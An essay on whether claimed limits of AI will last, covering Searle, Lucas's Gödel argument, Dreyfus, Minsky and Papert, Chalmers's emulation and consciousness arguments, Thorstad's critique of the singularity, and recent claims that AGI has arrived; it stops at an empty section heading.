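# Will the apparent limits of artificial intelligence last? The philosophical arguments and the evidence

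## What it means to say that machines have a limit

Philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists have argued for more than seventy years over what machines can never do or be. Some hold that no computer, however powerful, could understand a sentence or see every mathematical truth that a person can see. Others think one kind of program has a limit that a later kind will not have. Both views are limit claims, meaning claims that machines, or some kind of machine, cannot do or be a certain thing. Many recent limit claims concern large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions and solve problems.

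Somebody who says "a language model cannot understand water" may mean that the model will make mistakes about water, such as misjudging what happens to the papers on a desk when a full glass tips over. Anyone can check that by asking the model questions, as long as the questions contain no hints. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) describes how BERT, an early language model, scored close to humans on a test of following arguments. Researchers noticed that certain words in the answer options, including "not", helped to predict which option was right. When they altered the test to remove the hint, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of guessing.

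Someone else may accept that the answers are right but doubt what produces them. Perhaps the model has learned which words tend to follow "spilled" but has no world model of water, meaning an internal representation that lets it predict what would happen if things were different. Researchers can investigate this by looking inside the network, or by changing a situation slightly and seeing whether the answers change as they should. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes an example of the second method. In a classic psychological test, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the test-taker has to say what that person believes is inside. The psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, and found that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, could pass the original test and still miss the difference. Many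 of the errors on Ullman's tests went away when later researchers spelled out in the text what follows from a bag being transparent. Those errors, at least, seem to have come from gaps in the model's knowledge of bags rather than from a failure to grasp other people's beliefs.

A person may also mean that the model has never been wet or thirsty. Mitchell and Krakauer give the similar example of "tickle", a word that humans connect with a sensation and that a language model can connect only with other words. Or the person may mean that the model's word "water" is not about water and has a meaning only for the people who read it. Correct answers settle neither claim, because a person can accept that all the model's answers will be correct and still make either one. A theory of experience or of meaning would help, together with an argument that the machine does or does not satisfy it.

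The claim that a machine gives wrong answers is about performance, meaning what the system can do, and can be tested by observing its behaviour. Behaviour alone may not settle whether a machine lacks sensations or meanings, because that is a claim about mind, meaning what lies behind the behaviour. Claims about world models fall between the two, since a world model is internal but a poor one should eventually lead to bad predictions.

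### Four questions for any limit claim

Most of the differences between limit claims come out under four questions.

1. Is the claim about performance or about mind?
2. Does it cover every computer, one architecture, one kind of training data, or one product?
3. Is the obstacle logical, physical or practical? A logical obstacle follows from a proof or from the meaning of the terms. A physical one lies in something the machine lacks, such as a body or a certain chemistry. Practical obstacles are the wrong data or method, or a shortage of money or computing power.
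4. Does the claim carry a date?

The philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) shows why the scope of a claimed limit matters. Searle argues that a machine can think, since people are such machines. He accepts that an artefact could think if its makers duplicated the relevant causes in the brain, and that a digital computer could think, because at some level of description a brain also runs programs. He denies only that something could think solely because it runs the right program. Readers who remember him as saying that machines cannot think have mistaken this narrow denial for a general one.

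The kind of obstacle matters because only some obstacles are in-principle limits, meaning that no added data, computing power or engineering could remove them. A shortage of data is never an in-principle limit, however hard it is to fix, and the lack of a body is one only if nobody could build a body.

When a claim about the limits of machines can be proved wrong depends on the period it covers. *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992) quotes a forecast by Marvin Minsky, who headed the AI project at MIT, that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. That forecast could be checked once a generation had passed. The claim that machines will never do something could be refuted by one counterexample, but no number of failures would confirm it. The claim that machines cannot do something yet may be true when it is made and false a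 few months later.

When a claim leaves one of the questions open, people can disagree about it even if they expect the same things to happen. Mitchell and Krakauer report a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers, 51% of whom agreed that some model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language "in some nontrivial sense". The other 49% disagreed. The statement was more specific than most about training data and resources, but it left open whether "understand" referred to performance or to mind. Some of the people who gave opposite answers may therefore have expected the same behaviour from the same model.

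The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) causes a similar problem. It refers to a system with broad cognitive competence at about the human level, but authors differ on what that level is. One may mean a system that can do what a typical adult can do at a desk, while another may mean one that matches experts in every occupation, including those that involve physical work. "Machines will never reach AGI" could be false by the lower standard and true by the higher one, so its meaning is unclear until its author defines the term.

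### Six famous claims

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas made one of the broadest claims about the limits of machines. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), he argued from a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel that for any consistent machine capable of simple arithmetic, there is a truth that the machine cannot produce and a person can see. Searle claimed that running a program is never enough for understanding, even if the answers are perfect.

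In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad argued that symbols connected only to other symbols have no meaning of their own. He compared the situation to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. As *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out, Searle's criticism extends to neural networks, whereas Harnad criticized only purely symbolic programs and hoped to solve the problem by combining them with neural networks.

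Dreyfus claimed that everyday know-how cannot be put into a computer as facts and rules, but he conceded that nobody had proved this sort of AI impossible. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) proved that an early type of neural network cannot tell whether a drawing is all in one piece if each of its detectors covers only a small patch of the drawing. The most recent of the six is from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who wrote in a 2022 essay with the philosopher Jacob Browning that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence" (quoted in Mitchell and Krakauer).

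| Claim | Performance or mind | Scope | Obstacle | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas: no machine can do everything a mind can | Performance | Every computer | Logical | None |
| Searle: running a program is not enough for understanding | Mind | Every computer, so far as it only runs a program | Logical, though what is missing is physical | None |
| Harnad: symbols tied only to symbols lack meaning of their own | Mind | Purely symbolic systems | Logical | None |
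| Dreyfus: facts and rules cannot capture know-how | Performance | Rule-based programs | Practical | "For the time being at least" |
| Minsky and Papert: a network of small-patch detectors cannot recognise a connected figure | Performance | One architecture | Logical | None |
| LeCun: language alone will not yield human-like intelligence | Mostly performance | One kind of training data | Practical: the wrong data, in any quantity | None ("never") |

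Only the arguments from Lucas and Searle apply to every computer, and Searle's sets no limit on what a computer can do. Lucas's does, but he did not think the limit was large. He granted that machines might outdo people in nearly all respects, and he called the question they cannot answer "niggling, even trivial". He wanted to show that minds and machines differ, and any difference would be enough for that. So even a sound argument for an in-principle limit might not matter to somebody deciding whether a machine could do an accountant's job.

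The remaining claims are about particular ways of building machines, so whether they apply to current systems depends on how developers build those systems.

### How developers build a frontier system

The term "language model" now covers more than it did when many of the claims about language models were made. In 2023 Mitchell and Krakauer could describe such a model as a network that learns to predict a hidden part of a sentence, and prediction is still the first stage. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann, "unhappiness" becomes "un", "h" and "appiness", each with its own number. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of values that can encode what the token might mean, and adjusts that vector based on earlier tokens. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sport, and lose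 the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. The network then uses the adjusted vectors to calculate a probability for each token that could come next. Training repeats this over huge quantities of text, each time adjusting the network's parameters to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The same kind of network can process pictures, sound and video once software has turned them into tokens.

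Developers then fine-tune the network on sample instructions with good responses, and have people rate its answers so that it gives the preferred kind more often. In mathematics and programming, they can often replace the raters with a program that checks the final answer or runs the code. The model attempts a problem many times, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) makes successful attempts more likely. This reward does not depend on matching anything a person wrote, so the claim that a model only learns to imitate text fairly describes the prediction stage but not all of the training.

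Developers also train models to write out working steps before answering. These steps are themselves tokens, which the model produces one at a time and can draw on when producing later ones. According to Keller and Eisenmann, the steps improve results on various logic and relational reasoning tasks.

A model becomes an agent mostly through ordinary computer code, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness. The harness writes the prompts, calls tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and tracks the task's progress. It then feeds the results back to the model and repeats the cycle, without needing a person to guide each step. An agent, as the paper uses the term, acts, observes the effect and adapts what it does next.

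An extended model is a language model joined to images, sound, tools, memory or a robot body. Van Duijn and colleagues use "LLM" for both text-only and extended models, depending on context, but they flag the difference where it matters, which some writers do not. If a text-only model failed at long multiplication in 2021, that would be weak evidence about an extended model with a calculator. Conversely, if an extended model learned from video how water behaves, that would not count against Browning and LeCun's sentence, because it concerns language alone. Only a success by a text-only model would count against it.

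### Claims about mind that leave performance untouched

Searle's example assumes perfect performance. He imagines himself in a room, following rules for matching Chinese characters by shape, and supposes that his answers are as good as a native speaker's although he understands no Chinese. A computer that passes every test therefore does not refute his argument. He even agrees that people who met a robot with fully human behaviour would find it irresistible to attribute a mind to it, so long as they knew nothing more about it. But he thinks they should stop doing so if they learn that a formal program accounts for the behaviour.

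For the same reason, nobody can derive a failure from Searle's claim alone. If a machine does not understand water, it follows that it will fail at plumbing only if plumbing requires understanding. People who make this inference tend to leave that premise unstated, but an engineer would want to test it. Mitchell and Krakauer treat it as open. They ask whether very large systems of statistical correlations could produce abilities functionally equivalent to human understanding, whatever we call them.

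How far a machine could perform like a mind without having one also depends on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does and not by what it is made of. For a functionalist, thirst is whatever state is caused by a lack of water and causes a creature to look for a drink. Such a state might exist in silicon as well as in nerve cells. Searle argues against a computational version of this view, which he calls strong AI and which holds that the mind is to the brain as a program is to hardware.

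Functionalists can consider how a system produces its behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. One system might work out where the water from a tipped glass will run, while another retrieves a stored sentence about spills. Even if both gave the same answer, a functionalist could credit only the first with understanding, because the internal states of the two systems play different roles. Evidence about a network's internal workings is therefore useful to a functionalist. It matters much less to Searle, who holds that even a program that simulated every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain would not understand Chinese. Finding brain-like computation inside a language model would not persuade him that the model understands.

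### Limits that belong to one design

Minsky and Papert's 1969 theorem still holds. Their network, the perceptron, answers a yes-or-no question by adding up the weighted outputs of its detectors and comparing the total with a threshold. If each detector responds only to a patch of fixed size, no choice of weights will separate connected figures from disconnected ones, and neither more training nor a faster computer will help. The limit is permanent for that design. But Minsky and Papert also note in their introduction that a detector covering every point of the figure would make the computation possible. They set this option aside because it would defeat the purpose of studying local detectors. That was reasonable for their mathematics, but it does not prevent anyone from building a different machine.

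Besides the theorem, they also made a claim about the limits of neural networks that they had not proved. Their "intuitive judgment" was that the extension to networks of several layers was sterile. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. That is putting it strongly, but the language models of 2026 are all networks of many layers.

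Dreyfus's claim about facts and rules also applies to a particular kind of design. By 1992 he thought neural networks offered a more plausible account of skill, because they learn from examples of situations and responses without anyone writing down the rules. If a neural network now shows the common sense that the older programs lacked, he can still be right about those programs. The network's success would instead count against the broader claim that no computer, however it was built, could have common sense.

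## The case for expecting the limits to be overcome

Many claims about AI's limits are based on something machines lack, such as a body, a model of the world or the right chemistry. The argument is that AI lacks X and X is necessary for Y, so AI cannot do (or be) Y. A critic can reply that AI already has X, that Y does not need X, or that engineers can add X. These replies only answer objections. Anyone who expects the limits to be overcome also needs reasons to think that a machine could do what people do and that somebody will build one reasonably soon.

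### Three replies to a claimed lack

In *Going Whole Hog*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2025) call this kind of dispute a Game of Lacks. One of their examples is Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn's argument that a language model cannot assert anything. They argue that a speaker who asserts something must be open to sanction for breaking the rules of assertion. A sanction has to be bad for whoever receives it, and nothing, they say, is good or bad for a language model, because it has no interests. Cappelen and Dever point out that this argument links three lacks (no interests, so no sanctions, so no assertions), and an opponent has to refute only one step.

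Cappelen and Dever think that ChatGPT and similar systems already have beliefs, knowledge and goals, so they often reply that the systems have what a critic says they lack, sometimes in an unfamiliar form. If a critic objects that a language model cannot observe the world, they suggest that the electrical signals carrying text to the model might amount to a kind of perception, much as signals from the retina do in sight. This reply is easy to stretch too far. On a loose enough notion of perception, a thermostat perceives the room, and a critic could then grant that the model perceives without conceding anything of interest.

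Cappelen and Dever sometimes turn the critic's argument round. Suppose the police think Smith shot Jones, and a sceptic objects that the killer must have had a gun and Smith doesn't own one. If the police have a signed confession, and the sceptic knows only that most people in the area own no gun, the police should conclude that Smith has a gun. If they have only a motive, and have found no sign of a gun in Smith's house or the local gun shops' records, they should start to doubt that Smith did it. Both sides accept that the killer had a gun, so the right conclusion depends on whose evidence is stronger. Cappelen and Dever reason about language models in the same way. Anyone can see that Claude answers questions, they argue, so if answering questions takes understanding, Claude understands.

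A follower of Searle would say that we see only correct text being produced, which is less than answering in the full sense. Cappelen and Dever reply that they treat conversation as evidence of understanding, not as what understanding consists in, so they deny that their argument depends on functionalism. In their view, a thought experiment like Searle's room shows only that the evidence could mislead, just as a man found standing over a corpse with a knife could be innocent. That is a fair answer to someone who argues only that a mistake is possible. But Searle also thinks that learning that a formal program accounts for the behaviour should cancel the evidence. The two sides disagree about whether it should, and reversing the argument does not settle that disagreement.

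The reply that a feature is not necessary for thought or language is strongest with an example of something that thinks or speaks without it. Cappelen and Dever prefer to use people as examples, asking whether everybody who thinks and talks has the feature before accepting that it is required. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan has written that chatbots lack the shared "form of life" on which human understanding and trust depend. Cappelen and Dever answer that some people cannot live as the majority does, or choose not to, yet nobody doubts that they think and speak.

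Such examples usually remove only one thing at a time. A person who cannot see can still touch and hear, and a hermit still has a body and had a childhood. These cases show that thought survives the loss of any one of these things, but no human being lacks all of them at once, as a text-only model does.

The reply that engineers can add X comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), he restates most of the reasons people give for denying consciousness to language models as challenges for engineers. If a model has no senses, for example, engineers can try to build one that has them. This reply concedes the point about today's system, which makes it more modest than the other two and harder to refute. It works well against claims about one architecture or one kind of training data. It has no force against Searle if engineers only add more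 programming, because his argument applies to programs of any length.

Cappelen and Dever's book examines eight things that AI systems supposedly lack: a concept of truth, a connection between words and things, a body, justification for claims, pleasure and displeasure, world models, meaning that does not derive from somebody else's, and wellbeing. They admit at the end that each one raised questions on which philosophers disagree and may never stop disagreeing, so readers should probably have little confidence in any of the theories they favour. They are almost as sure that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France as they are that most people do, but their confidence in their own philosophical arguments is "orders of magnitude lower".

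The admission weakens both sides. If nobody knows whether belief requires a body, AI's lack of a body doesn't establish that it has no beliefs, but nobody can assume that belief is possible without a body either. The games can therefore remove a reason for thinking that machines must fail, but they leave open whether machines will succeed.

### Turing on why people believe in limits

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing listed things that people said machines would never do, including having a sense of humour, making mistakes, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new. He noted that people seldom gave any support for these claims, and he suspected that they were generalising from the thousands of machines they had seen in their lives. Those machines were ugly, and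 each did one narrow job and was useless for a slightly different one, so people concluded that all machines must be like that.

Turing thought it was poor induction to infer the limits of machines from those people had already seen, because they were a small and unrepresentative sample. Many of their limitations came from having very little storage, a constraint that need not apply to digital computers. He compared the mistake to English children deciding that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

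Turing's diagnosis explains where a belief comes from, but a belief with a bad origin can still be true. The diagnosis also covers only claims about limits that rest on experience with machines, which excludes the theorem Minsky and Papert proved about small-patch detectors. Someone who saw a chatbot fail at a puzzle in 2023 and concluded that language models cannot reason was relying on that kind of experience. The same caution applies to predictions that the limits will be overcome, since a few years of fast progress are also a small sample.

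Turing also noticed that people were unimpressed when he described how a machine might do one of the things on the list of what machines supposedly cannot do. Any method he described had to be mechanical, and so it seemed "rather base". Cappelen and Dever find the same reaction in recent writing about language models, such as the AI critic Gary Marcus's description of them as "little more than autocomplete on steroids". They call this mistake the "just an X" fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it does not follow that he is just a basketball player, and a hundred-dollar bill is worth a hundred dollars even though it is made of dyed linen and cotton.

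A critic could repair the argument by adding the premise that text prediction fully explains everything the system does. Cappelen and Dever object that nobody has produced such an explanation, for language models or for brains. They add that the critic has to say whether "everything" includes understanding a question. If it does, the critic has accepted that the system understands, and if it doesn't, the critic has assumed the conclusion.

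### Brains as evidence that it can be done

Brains are physical systems that produce intelligence, so at least one kind of physical system can do so. This is a positive reason to think that machines could match people. The blogger Masley gives a popular version of the argument in *Ideas from philosophy I use to think about AI*. He defines a machine as a physical system that processes information, follows deterministic or probabilistic rules and produces outputs from inputs. Under his definition, a brain is a very complex machine, and billions of brains already exist, so a machine that does everything a brain does is possible.

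The argument is sound if everything with causal power is physical. Masley reports that 52% of professional philosophers accept or lean towards this view, called physicalism. But the conclusion is modest, and Searle accepts it too, since he also calls people thinking machines. Most claims about AI's limits concern digital computers or some narrower class of device. The existence of brains does not show that a computer could do what brains do, so that needs a separate argument.

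Chalmers tried to do so in an earlier paper, *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). His emulation argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate that machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI, by which he means artificial intelligence of at least human level.

It follows that there will be AI before long unless something gets in the way. Chalmers calls such obstacles defeaters, and his examples are disasters, a lack of interest and deliberate prevention.

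Emulating a brain means simulating its parts and their interactions on a computer closely enough to reproduce what the whole brain does. The premise about emulation therefore assumes that a computer can calculate the relevant processes accurately enough, and that people will learn enough about the brain to set up the calculation. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reject this premise because they think nobody can write adequate mathematics for a system as complex as a brain.

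The premise that an emulation would be an AI depends on functionalism only for some purposes. Chalmers (2023) understands intelligence as roughly the capacity for sophisticated goal-directed behaviour. On this definition, an emulation that behaves as a person would is intelligent, and no theory of mind is needed to show it. Functionalism is needed only for the stronger conclusion that the emulation would also think and feel. Without functionalism or something like it, the emulation argument can refute claims that AI cannot perform as people do, but not claims that it cannot have a mind.

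Masley supports functionalism with a well-known thought experiment. Suppose surgeons replace one of his neurons with a silicon chip that sends and receives the same signals. His behaviour stays the same, so when he looks at a tree he still says he sees a tree. He thinks it would be strange if part of his visual field had gone dark and he never mentioned it. The same reasoning applies to each further neuron replaced, until his brain is mostly silicon.

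The thought experiment is less decisive than it looks. The chip is stipulated to send the same signals, so Masley would say "I see a tree" whether or not his experience had changed, and his saying it is not evidence either way. It would still be odd for his experience to fade while he went on describing the tree correctly, and many people reject the possibility for that reason. Searle has little reason to change his view, because he does not think behaviour has to change when experience does.

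Chalmers's evolution argument is that since evolution produced human-level intelligence, people can do so too before long. Evolution had no foresight or understanding of what it was making, whereas engineers can plan, copy what works and abandon what does not. The argument does not require copying a brain, so a successful machine might be nothing like one.

The evolutionary argument is weakest in what it infers from evolution's success. Evolution had billions of years and a planet full of organisms, and engineers may not be able to make up for that with planning. Also, intelligent creatures will always find that intelligence evolved where they live, even if it evolves on only one planet in a trillion. Its evolution here therefore proves that intelligence can evolve, but is little evidence of how easily it does.

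### From "possible" to "soon"

Masley acknowledges that the existence argument predicts little. He writes that a machine that matches the brain might arrive tomorrow, or it might be thousands of years away and need a kind of science that nobody has yet imagined.

Chalmers was also cautious about dates in 2010. By "before long" he meant within centuries. He thought the main obstacle was software, since nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI within the next few decades, although he put its chance of arriving before 2100 at somewhat over one half. A reader can accept both of his arguments and still think that every claimed limit of current technology will last a lifetime.

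People who expect faster progress add further premises, one of which is that there are several routes to overcoming the limits. Engineers might emulate a brain, evolve programs, write them directly or train them on data, and only one of these has to work. If three routes each had a 40% chance of success and were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 78%. But the routes are not independent, because all of them fail if Landgrebe and Smith are right about the mathematics of complex systems.

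Another premise is that the remaining obstacles are specific enough to work on. The best example is Chalmers's 2023 article, in which he discusses at length six features that language models lacked and that consciousness might require.

| Possible requirement | Why a language model might fall short | What engineers could do |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | It has no carbon-based chemistry | Nothing, if the requirement is real; Chalmers doubts that it is |
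| Senses and a body | It receives only text | Join it to cameras and to physical or virtual bodies |
| Models of the world and of itself | It confabulates and contradicts itself | Train systems that have more robust models |
| Recurrent processing (feedback loops) | Information flows almost entirely in one direction | Use recurrent networks and added memory |
| Global workspace (a central store that makes information available to the rest of the system) | Standard designs do not seem to have one | Link separate modules through a shared space |
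| Unified agency | It takes on many personas and lacks stable goals | Train a model on the data of one individual, or on the way one animal perceives and acts |

Chalmers thinks these obstacles are temporary, except perhaps for biology. Each of the other five already has a research programme, and in most cases simple systems with the missing feature already exist. He thinks it would be reasonable to be more than 50% confident that sophisticated systems with all five features will exist within a decade of his talk, which he first gave in November 2022, so by about 2032.

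He also roughly estimates the probability that current and future systems are conscious. If each of the six features has at least a one-in-three chance of being required, and these chances are independent, the chance that none is required is at most (2/3)⁶, or about 9%. He therefore puts the probability that current models are conscious below one in ten. For future systems, he multiplies the 50% chance of building them by a 50% chance that they would be conscious if built, which gives 25%. He warns readers not to take the exact numbers seriously.

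These figures are about consciousness, which Chalmers distinguishes from intelligence, so they are not evidence about whether a machine could manage a company or repair a boiler. Only the form of the argument applies to those tasks. It involves listing what is missing, finding out whether anybody knows how to supply it, and estimating how long that will take. For boiler repair, the list would probably include a reliable sense of touch and might not include a global workspace.

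This form of the argument has its own weakness, because every obstacle has to be overcome, whereas only one of several possible routes has to work. Someone who treats the five features as independent would have to be about 87% confident of each to be 50% confident that all five will arrive within ten years. That is demanding, although progress on one feature may well help with the others. Chalmers also admits that there may be requirements nobody has thought of, which engineers cannot work on until they are identified.

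The last premise is that resources keep growing. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. The philosopher Thorstad gives both figures in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), but thinks people conclude too much from such trends.

Thorstad argues against the idea that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He says that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, then gives four reasons to expect growth to slow.

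- Good ideas become harder to find. Between the 1950s and the 2000s, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over forty to less than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling from 1971 to 2014, but only because the industry spent enormously more on research while each unit of research became eighteen times less productive.
- One bottleneck can hold up everything else. If engineers could make nine-tenths of a program's running time disappear, the program would still run only ten times faster.
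- Energy, money and the laws of physics run out. Some transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Performance grows more slowly than computing power. A survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains.

Thorstad also rejects a premise that Chalmers used in 2010 to argue for runaway growth after human-level AI. Chalmers held that more intelligent designers always build proportionately more intelligent systems, and pointed to the difference between Turing's designs and an average person's. Thorstad replies that one case from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, is weak evidence about later stages. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer.

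Thorstad's reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion are much weaker against the claim that machines will overcome their present limits. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and he allows that diminishing returns may not greatly threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Human-level performance is a fixed target, so steady linear progress would eventually reach it, even though such progress would never produce an intelligence explosion.

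Thorstad's criticism does apply to the word "eventually". If each equal step in performance takes ten times as much computing power as the last, three more steps take a thousand times as much, and the money might run out before anyone can build the machine. A trend in chess ratings also doesn't show that more computing power will supply a feature missing from the design. Thorstad therefore gives no reason to think that any limit is permanent, but he does give a good reason to distrust dates obtained by extending a line on a graph. In most cases, the argument that a limit will be overcome soon has to rest on progress against specific obstacles.

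### The claim that general intelligence has already arrived

A shorter way to close the gap between "possible" and "soon" is to argue that artificial general intelligence already exists. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a Comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) conclude that current language models have general intelligence by reasonable standards. The four researchers are a philosopher, a computer scientist, a linguist and a specialist in data science and philosophy. They informally define a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can.

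A good deal of their argument consists of removing demands that they think people add to this definition. They call four features inessential:

- Perfection: experts make mistakes in their own fields.
- Universal mastery: no individual can do every cognitive task.
- Similarity to humans: the human brain is only one possible design for an intelligent system.
- Superintelligence: a system can match people without surpassing them.

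Chen and colleagues then sort the evidence into three levels, which Erika Johnson describes in a report for the University of California. At the Turing-test level, a system has basic literacy and can hold an adequate conversation. Johnson mentions an experiment from March 2025 in which judges, chatting by text, took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they correctly identified the actual humans. The expert level includes gold-medal performance at an olympiad, problem-solving at PhD level in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues hold that the best language models have reached the first two levels, and that the superhuman level is irrelevant because hardly any person reaches it.

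They also answer ten objections: that language models are parrots, lack world models, understand only words, have no bodies, lack agency, have no sense of self, learn inefficiently, hallucinate, bring too little economic benefit, and have an alien kind of intelligence. They mostly reply that intelligence does not require what the models supposedly lack. On agency, they compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which would count as intelligent if it answered every question correctly, even if it spoke only when consulted. They answer the objection about bodies in much the same way.

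One argument that AI systems do not lack world models relies on an undemanding definition. According to an extract that a commenter posted under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, having a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. This definition makes the claim about a system's answers rather than its internal workings. Critics who take a world model to be an internal representation would want to see good predictions in unfamiliar cases, not just correct answers in familiar ones.

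The answer about learning has a similar problem. Children learn a concept from a few examples and language models need huge amounts of text, but Chen and colleagues point out that somebody who takes ten years to become a chess master plays as well as somebody who takes one. That is true of chess, where the skill stays the same, but a new job may require a worker to learn a new skill within days. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, which Thorstad mentions as one way to measure intelligence. On that definition, slow learning counts directly against a system's intelligence.

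Other critics object to the Comment's terms. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) complains that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". A system could be intelligent in a general way and still fall short of what many people mean by AGI. Daniel Story, in a comment on Daily Nous, points out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, yet accuse people who ask for human abilities such as motor control of an anthropocentric bias. Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus reject the conclusion itself, because they hold that statistical approximation is not intelligence.

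The Comment makes one kind of claim about AI's limits harder to defend, though it does not show that the limits have gone. A critic who says that language models lack general intelligence because they make mistakes, or because nobody has seen one revolutionise physics, must either deny general intelligence to most people or explain why machines have to meet a higher standard.

Chen and colleagues also argue that some critics revise their claims about the limits of AI after each success, always predicting failure just beyond what systems have achieved so far, and that a hypothesis revised in this way is not a compelling scientific theory. The charge is fair against a critic who says that models cannot do mathematics, then that they cannot do hard mathematics, then that they cannot do original mathematics, and never admits to having been wrong. But a critic who said at the start which result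 would refute the claim, and gave the claim up when that result came in, is revising a theory in the light of evidence, which is ordinary science. Forecasts of success can also be pushed back when they fail. Minsky predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation, and it was not.

The charge also misses Lucas and Searle, neither of whom had to revise his claim when machines improved.

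## The case that no computer can have general intelligence

Lucas based his claim about machines on a theorem, not on anything machines had failed to do. The physicist Roger Penrose later took up the same argument. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, rely instead on the mathematics of systems such as the weather and the brain. Lucas wanted to show only that a computer cannot equal a mind in every respect, whereas Landgrebe and Smith think no computer will ever match even the general intelligence of a crow.

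### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them, stated precisely enough that a machine could check every step. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. In his first incompleteness theorem, Gödel proved in 1931 that for any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic, there are statements about whole numbers that the system can neither prove nor disprove.

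Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, so that a claim such as "there is no proof of this formula" becomes a claim about numbers, which the system can express. He used these codes to build a sentence, usually called G, that amounts to "this system contains no proof of this sentence". As Lucas explains, if the system proved G, then G would be false, and a consistent system cannot prove a falsehood of this kind. The system therefore does not prove G, and since that is what G states, G is true.

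Adding G to the axioms makes G provable, but the result is a new formal system with an unprovable sentence of its own.

### From the theorem to the mind

Lucas's argument takes five steps from here.

1. A machine that follows definite rules corresponds to a formal system, and the statements it can produce as true are the system's theorems.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a sentence G that it cannot produce as true.
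3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the person's mind is not that machine.
5. The same reasoning works against any machine that anybody proposes, so the mind is not a machine.

Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, explained that he could have used a theorem of Turing's, which is easier to prove and applies directly to computers, but that Gödel's gave him "something more". Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. People may be unable to do this either, so Turing's theorem alone would not separate them from computers. Gödel's theorem provides a sentence that people can apparently see to be true.

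The weak point is the claim that a person can "see" that G is true. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that G is true if the system is consistent, and the system can prove that conditional too. The system cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A person therefore has an advantage over the machine only if they know that the machine is consistent. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes the supposed human advantage as the ability to intuit the consistency of many systems that cannot prove their own consistency.

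That is plausible for some systems. Most mathematicians are confident that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent. But a program that works from the stronger axioms of set theory can prove that the axioms of arithmetic are consistent, and then prove G for arithmetic. Being able to establish G for one particular system therefore doesn't set people apart from computers. Lucas needs a person to establish G for the system that supposedly matches all of that person's own mathematical thinking, which would require knowing that none of this thinking ever leads to a contradiction.

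It is hard to see how anybody could know that human mathematical reasoning is consistent. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from principles he took to be laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them. Minsky argued that human mathematical understanding need not be consistent, since people can believe false ideas. Penrose replied that mistakes mathematicians can correct are irrelevant, and that only the claims they regard as unassailable matter. That is a reasonable idealisation, but it makes consistency harder to check, because nobody has a list of what mathematicians would accept after unlimited correction, and principles that look safe can be inconsistent, as Frege's were.

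A person could also be a machine without knowing which one. The rules of a machine equivalent to a human brain might fill a library, and a person who cannot write those rules down cannot construct the Gödel sentence for them or judge whether it is true.

An early reply to Lucas, *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), likened his argument to "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". Critics have illustrated the trick with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so he cannot assert it and stay consistent, and everyone else can see that it is true. Nobody infers that everyone else has a kind of mind that Lucas lacks, because the difference arises only from the sentence referring to him.

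### Whether a program behaves like a formal system

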